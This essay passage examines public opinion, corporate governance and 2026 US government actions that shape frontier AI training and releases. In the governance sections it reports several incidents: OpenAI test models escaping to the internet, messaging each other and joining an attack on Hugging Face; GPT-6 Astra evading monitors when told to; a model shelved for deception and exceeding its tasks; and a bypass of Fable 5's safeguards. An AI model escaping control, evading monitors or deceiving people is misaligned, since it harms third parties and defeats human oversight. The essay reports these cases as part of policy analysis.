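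An industry lobbyist could truthfully report that half of Americans think innovation is very important, and a campaigner could truthfully report that only one in eight puts it first. Both results can be right, since many people value innovation but value safety more. (The samples also differ, and "human control" is not quite the same thing as "safety".)

Even offering a "not sure" option can affect a poll's results. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, compared with 19% in *Trump and AI*, where 29% said they were not sure.

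Many people who answer these questions know little about AI. Only about 23% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents correctly answered all three easy multiple-choice questions, one of which asked them to recognise Anthropic as an AI company. Respondents also chose the first proposal listed 56% of the time, a larger effect than that of having governments rather than firms write the rules. Random ordering stops this from biasing the estimates, but the effect suggests that many respondents had no firm view on who should regulate AI. Their preference for safety looks more solid, because those who got all three questions right favoured it about as much as everyone else did.

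Campaign groups pay for many polls on AI and can choose wording that suits them, so it helps to compare their results with polls from sponsors who have different interests. In spring 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to out-compete China in technology. In that survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9% preferred speed. The public's preference for safety is therefore not only a result of how safety campaigners word their questions.

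That question did mention a drawback, slower development, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see it as one. Asking about falling behind China would be a more serious test. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 78% rated oversight that highly. At least half of the respondents must therefore have rated both at 6 or higher, and the ratings don't show which they would give up. Support for slowing AI could turn out to be as shallow as support for the nuclear freeze was.

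Obvious costs may also have affected the local officials' answers. While 72% of them supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, 58% opposed a universal basic income, the only AI policy in the survey that met strong opposition. It was also one of the most visibly expensive policies, though some officials would presumably oppose it regardless of cost.

### Few people put AI first

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI in its January to July results. The closest one, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in every other month, far below the 20% in the *AI 2027* scenario. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under other headings,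 such as jobs, but only 1% named unemployment or jobs that month.

When people were shown a list of 39 issues in a poll that Gizmodo reported in spring 2026, AI ranked only 29th, but its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. This is compatible with Gallup's flat figures, because an issue can move a long way up a list before many people name it as the country's biggest problem.

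Worry about AI was more common by the autumn, especially among Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious. But AI still wasn't near the top of voters' priorities before the November midterms. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. An AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

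A politician who ignores the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast may lose few votes as long as most of them choose between candidates on other issues. The risk would grow if an accident or a wave of layoffs led more of them to vote based on AI.

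## Company records: boards, founders and staff

Voters do not choose the directors of AI companies, so public opinion can affect a training run only by worrying somebody inside the company or by changing the law. The board of directors has the highest formal authority in the company. It can replace the chief executive, and people often assume that it also approves the largest training runs. AI companies don't publish their boards' minutes, but they publish rules about who decides what. Lawsuits, stock market filings and unhappy employees have revealed some of what happens in practice.

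### Who approves a training run

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the most detailed rules. A group of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a model's test results and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board's safety committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

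Most of these rules concern releases. They affect training mainly when a model has, or OpenAI expects it to have, "Critical" capabilities, which could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, but the framework has no separate step for approving the start of a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, has no such step either.

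Anthropic's rules came closer to covering training. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions that raised safety questions. If a model might need stronger safeguards, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether to go ahead, then informed the board. The board had to approve changes to the policy, but not individual training runs. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils review the company's plans when a model nears a dangerous capability.

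| Written rules | Start of training | Release | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | No separate approval | Chief executive or his designee | The board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer, if the run raises safety questions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, at least by replacing the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No separate approval | Internal councils, for models with dangerous capabilities | Presumably Google's senior executives |

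None of these rules requires a board to approve a large training run. Directors may still discuss the biggest runs informally, and a chief executive would be unwise to spend a billion dollars on a run the directors opposed. But anyone who claims that boards approve training runs needs evidence other than the published rules.

### A test that continued

Some of the most consequential decisions never reach the chief executive. In spring 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in closed computer environments, and the models found a way out to the internet. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, assembled a timeline from what OpenAI and its researchers later disclosed.

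OpenAI staff noticed in May that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, employees investigating suspicious activity traced it to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, which OpenAI fixed before resuming testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

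Nobody outside the company knows whether any director had heard about the earlier warnings. The employees would not have needed a board vote to stop the tests in June, and doing so would probably have prevented the attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted its largest run on 28 August.

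OpenAI's pause is what we would expect if companies decide on training, since the run stopped when the company's own leaders became alarmed. The announcement doesn't name the person who ordered the pause or mention the board. It is also OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how much training stopped. The attack is better established, because Hugging Face reported it independently.

### Budgets and computing contracts

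Boards probably influence training more through money than through safety rules. Directors normally vote on large fundraising rounds and very large contracts, and a developer has to reserve chips long before a training run starts. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A board that approves commitments that large has more or less decided that the company will keep training large models, since the company must pay for the chips even if it doesn't use them.

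A computing contract roughly determines how much the company can train, but not which model comes next or how carefully staff test it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive is responsible for finding resources for such safeguards, so he decides the safety budget unless the board objects.

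Investors can use money to change who has power in a company, even without a seat on its board. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. The Japanese investor SoftBank offered $30 billion if OpenAI removed the caps, and threatened to invest only $20 billion if it didn't. OpenAI removed them in its 2025 restructuring.

### The committee that can stop a release

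OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee himself. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left the committee that September. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) called it an independent oversight committee and named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as its chair. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was saying that the committee had the authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

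The committee's powers became harder to take away in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is also legally committed to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had enough legal leverage over the change to demand concessions. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not investors' returns. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release.

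Voters elect both attorneys general, so elected officials helped preserve a veto point inside a private company. Few voters followed the year of negotiations, so this looks more like quiet politics than a response to public pressure. The outcome also shows that a company doesn't always get everything it wants through quiet politics, since OpenAI's first proposal would have left the nonprofit with almost no control over the business.

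The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, against the company and Altman. Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Court testimony is better evidence than a press release, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or for how long. If the delays were short, the company may have had little reason to resist.

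The coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. In early September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee can veto. The coalition is a committed critic of OpenAI, but the company could answer most of these points by publishing a few documents.

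### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The first big test of these arrangements after the Hugging Face attack was GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. The company slowed the model's development and added tests. It released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that the model did reach the Critical level. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the first users were a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities.

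OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respects limits better than its predecessor and is harder to misuse. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. These are mostly the company's own measurements. The overview is more credible because OpenAI included the unfavorable monitoring results when it was free to leave them out.

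The safety committee could have stopped the release. The overview does not mention the committee, so readers can't tell whether its members studied the evidence or simply raised no objection. OpenAI had written in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Not For Private Gain point out that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without making that update, and argue that the company was improvising the safeguards. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was working on a new version.

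OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, the staff behind the framework, that month and gave the team's work to other groups, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may have mattered little if the same people continued the work elsewhere, but it made it harder for outsiders to know who was responsible.

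Six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the safety committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Companies rarely give someone with that opinion a say over their products.

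The OpenAI Foundation made Christiano a full member of its own board but only a non-voting observer on the company's, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both. He can therefore vote in the committee on whether to stop a model, but not on company board decisions such as whether to buy the chips for the next one. The attorneys general had required a second director, in addition to Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint one. Christiano seems to meet that requirement.

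His appointment also shows how small the group of qualified people is. The Foundation said he was still an adviser at the government's testing centre, where he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentions critics who think AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. His appointment could have that effect even if OpenAI mainly wanted his expertise.

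### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

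This is decent evidence that safety tests can stop a release even when a company has a launch date and strong competitors. It is weaker evidence about who inside OpenAI has the power to stop one. Jain's explanation is consistent with Altman deciding on his staff's advice or with the committee insisting. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and goes beyond its instructions. The setback was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

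Only OpenAI knows how close the decision was. If it had released the model with the same test results, outsiders might never have learned that anyone had doubts. The public is therefore more likely to hear about cases where a company's safety process worked than cases where someone overrode it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, by contrast, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Their special shares pay no dividends but let them elect directors. The idea is that people who don't profit from Anthropic's growth will choose directors who are willing to slow it down.

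Anthropic gave more details in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

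Campaigners who buy Anthropic shares to outvote its management will therefore fail. They would also fail at Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes.

The trust has no direct say over training runs or releases. The chief executive makes those decisions, and the trust chooses directors who can replace him. If the trustees disagreed with a release, they would probably have to threaten his job. There is no public record of them doing so, which could mean they have agreed with every important decision, they settle disagreements privately, or they have little influence.

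The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it. Under terms the company published earlier, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, the founders could block any such attempt to weaken the trust, but would need some other stockholders' votes to weaken it themselves.

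### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used the power that Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on. Four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their position was very strong on paper, because they were acting for a nonprofit whose legal duty was to its mission, and the investors had no vote.

Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and then to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

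The letter spread much like the riot in Granovetter's model. It had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 about a day later. Signing was risky for the first few people but safe once nearly everyone had signed. Microsoft's offer lowered everyone's threshold at once by removing the fear of unemployment.

The employees' motives are less clear. Many were loyal to Altman or thought the company would collapse without him. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors never explained their reasons in enough detail to win the staff over. A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they worried about the safety of OpenAI's products, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review.

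The episode shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive can be of little use if the people who build the models would rather follow him, but not that staff or investors overruled a board on a safety question. A board with a clear public explanation and a successor whom the staff respected might have won. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If that is right, the directors had no influence on a major release decision, even though they could have dismissed the chief executive who made it.

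### Employees who protest

Employees can also try to change what their company does. Those who do are an activist minority with an unusual advantage, because a developer can ignore outside protesters more easily than researchers it can't replace.

Employees' best-known success was at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, in which the American military used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

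Google gave up fairly little by conceding to its staff on Maven. The contract was small for a company of its size, while the engineers who objected had scarce skills and could easily find work elsewhere. The military continued Maven with other contractors, so the staff had much less influence over how the military used AI than over Google.

The concession didn't last either. In 2022 Google became one of four companies to share a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its work for the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons and surveillance, which employees had won but could not stop managers from reversing. By then the industry had shed many jobs and competition over AI had become fiercer, so employees had less leverage and refusing military work looked more expensive.

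Employees who disagree with their company can also resign and criticise it in public. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they disparaged the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, refused to sign one. OpenAI gave up the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

The risks of dissent became an issue again on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

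The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

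Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a company that holds dangerous models needs rules about secrets, and people who test those models need to speak frankly to outside evaluators. The effect on colleagues may be the same either way. Anyone who was already unsure what they could tell an evaluator now has a reason to say less, and METR would have no way of knowing what it had missed.

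Even so, doubts among staff seem widespread. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

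"Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. A confidential survey of staff would be much better evidence. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft was ready to hire them all to do the same work, but employees who want training to stop have no equivalent offer. Their threat to resign will also weaken if AI systems do more of the research, because the company will need its staff less.

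Employees at the two companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out.

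## Government records: officials, experts and the release of frontier models

Officials can persuade a company to hold back a model, threaten the company, or overrule it if they have the legal authority. American officials did all three in 2026, little more than a year after the same administration had promised to leave AI companies alone. Officials in the previous administration had also worried about advanced AI, so official opinion has changed twice since 2023.

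### Two letters, a summit and an election

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no developer paused. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

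In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was easier to sign than the pause letter because it contained no specific demands.

Governments moved quickly that year. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit about a week after the statement. Just before the summit, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set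 up an institute to test models.

The experts probably deserve some of the credit, but company leaders had at least as much access. Sunak had met the three chief executives about a week before the statement came out. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries about AI. Governments agreed only to mild measures, since neither the summit nor Biden's order let anyone block a model.

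The agreement ended when new officials took over. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

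The experts had not changed their minds. An international scientific report led by Bengio still described severe risks that January, and in October he and many others signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Voters had replaced the officials, and Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order, so in one sense voters caused the reversal. But hardly any of them can have chosen a president because of his AI policy.

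### Mythos and the order that Trump nearly didn't sign

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House then began considering an executive order. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

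According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a draft of the order that companies reportedly saw on 19 May called on developers to submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order two days later. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who stepped down in March as Trump's AI and crypto czar, had phoned the president that day to object. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, also called him to object. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the campaign worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office who wanted AI to develop faster. OpenAI reportedly supported the order. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback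 derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June anyway, as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on classified tests of how well a model can hack. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

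The order counts these 30 days from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as the time before the later public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

The order is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal policy had shifted from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The order would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but deceives its users, although OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that kind of fault.

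### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both versions for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

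The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security reports that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, relied on two powers. One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

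The legal basis for using these powers on Fable 5 was doubtful. Since 2009 the department had told companies three times that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the software was not moved. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The department had also turned a rule aimed at particular countries' intelligence services into a worldwide ban that covered even a Canadian working in San Francisco. One customer with employees in Canada sued. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Commerce could have treated each of the model's answers as controlled technology, but notes that the letter targeted the models themselves.

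Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies are said to have unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method only got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. It also reports that several older models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5.

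Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check it. The government has published no evidence of its own. When members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, he would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risk, and named CAISI as the office that does such work. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. Still, it would be odd for a department to recall a product whose safeguards its own testers had found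 so strong.

Kessler also said that no other department had to approve the letter, and none did. The NSA's director, who under the order of 2 June was supposed to judge which models were dangerous, therefore had no formal part in the first big decision about one.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

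By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and significant computing power. Some of this continued work the company had done voluntarily for nearly two years. The rest was less clearly voluntary, because Anthropic offered it while its best product was off the market or had only just been allowed back.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

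On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this but had not ordered it. Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned to launch the model openly that day. OpenAI told Fortune that it had proposed names and officials had given feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack.

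OpenAI complied but said that this should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The request delayed OpenAI by only about two weeks, but in mid-2026 that was long enough for a competitor to release something better.

OpenAI could have refused, but it was deciding two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best model. Kessler later made the connection explicit when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

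In July the administration went further and began deciding which organisations would get early access to new models, two people told CNBC (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases, which appears to conflict with Lutnick's announcement that it had approved one.

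### A framework that outsiders can't read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review process. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what they had written. The order classifies the tests of hacking ability, which is reasonable, since publishing them would help developers train for them and might help attackers. It doesn't require anyone to keep the rest of the framework secret or to publish it.

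Government staff briefed invited companies on the framework on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, even though the order required officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Companies without an invitation and allied governments did not know the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An American ally could not tell whether it might qualify as a trusted partner.

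The plan would exempt cheaper "open" models, which anyone can download and run, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models. Its staff attended the briefings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. That timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but officials had another good reason for the exemption. A government can't limit a downloadable model to trusted partners once it has been released.

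Keeping the framework secret helps the companies that were included in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. This is a nearly pure case of quiet politics, because voters and most of Congress can't object to a clause they haven't read.

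### Is it licensing?

In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model, all without a law from Congress. His organisation is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime.

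The order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises. A later clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of those powers on Fable 5. Conner sees this as contradicting the order, but the order never protected a developer from those powers if it declined to volunteer.

| Office | What it did in 2026 | What it can compel |
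|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Its director decides which models the June order covers | Nothing under the order |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Required export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export licences, though lawyers dispute whether access to a model is an export |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tested models before release | Nothing; it relies on agreements with developers |
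| Treasury Department | Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and helped lead work on the framework | Nothing under the order |
| Department of Defense | Named Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Can keep a supplier out of defence work |

An essay in Just Security argues that the courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. They might, but only if somebody sued and was able to wait for a ruling. Anthropic objected publicly but also negotiated in private, and it had its models back within three weeks. Lifting the controls also made a court ruling on them less likely.

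I think "licensing" fairly describes June and July, when two companies in a row needed officials' consent to sell their best model to the public. I am less certain that it describes the autumn, because nobody outside the process knows what officials asked of later models. A real licence would also give companies some protection, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, and several bills in Congress would create such a process.

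Other officials have been trying out their existing powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

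The longest fight between officials and an AI company is over the government's use of a model, not its release to the public. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence work. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

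Two courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that updates its models, including the developers the Pentagon prefers.

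On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

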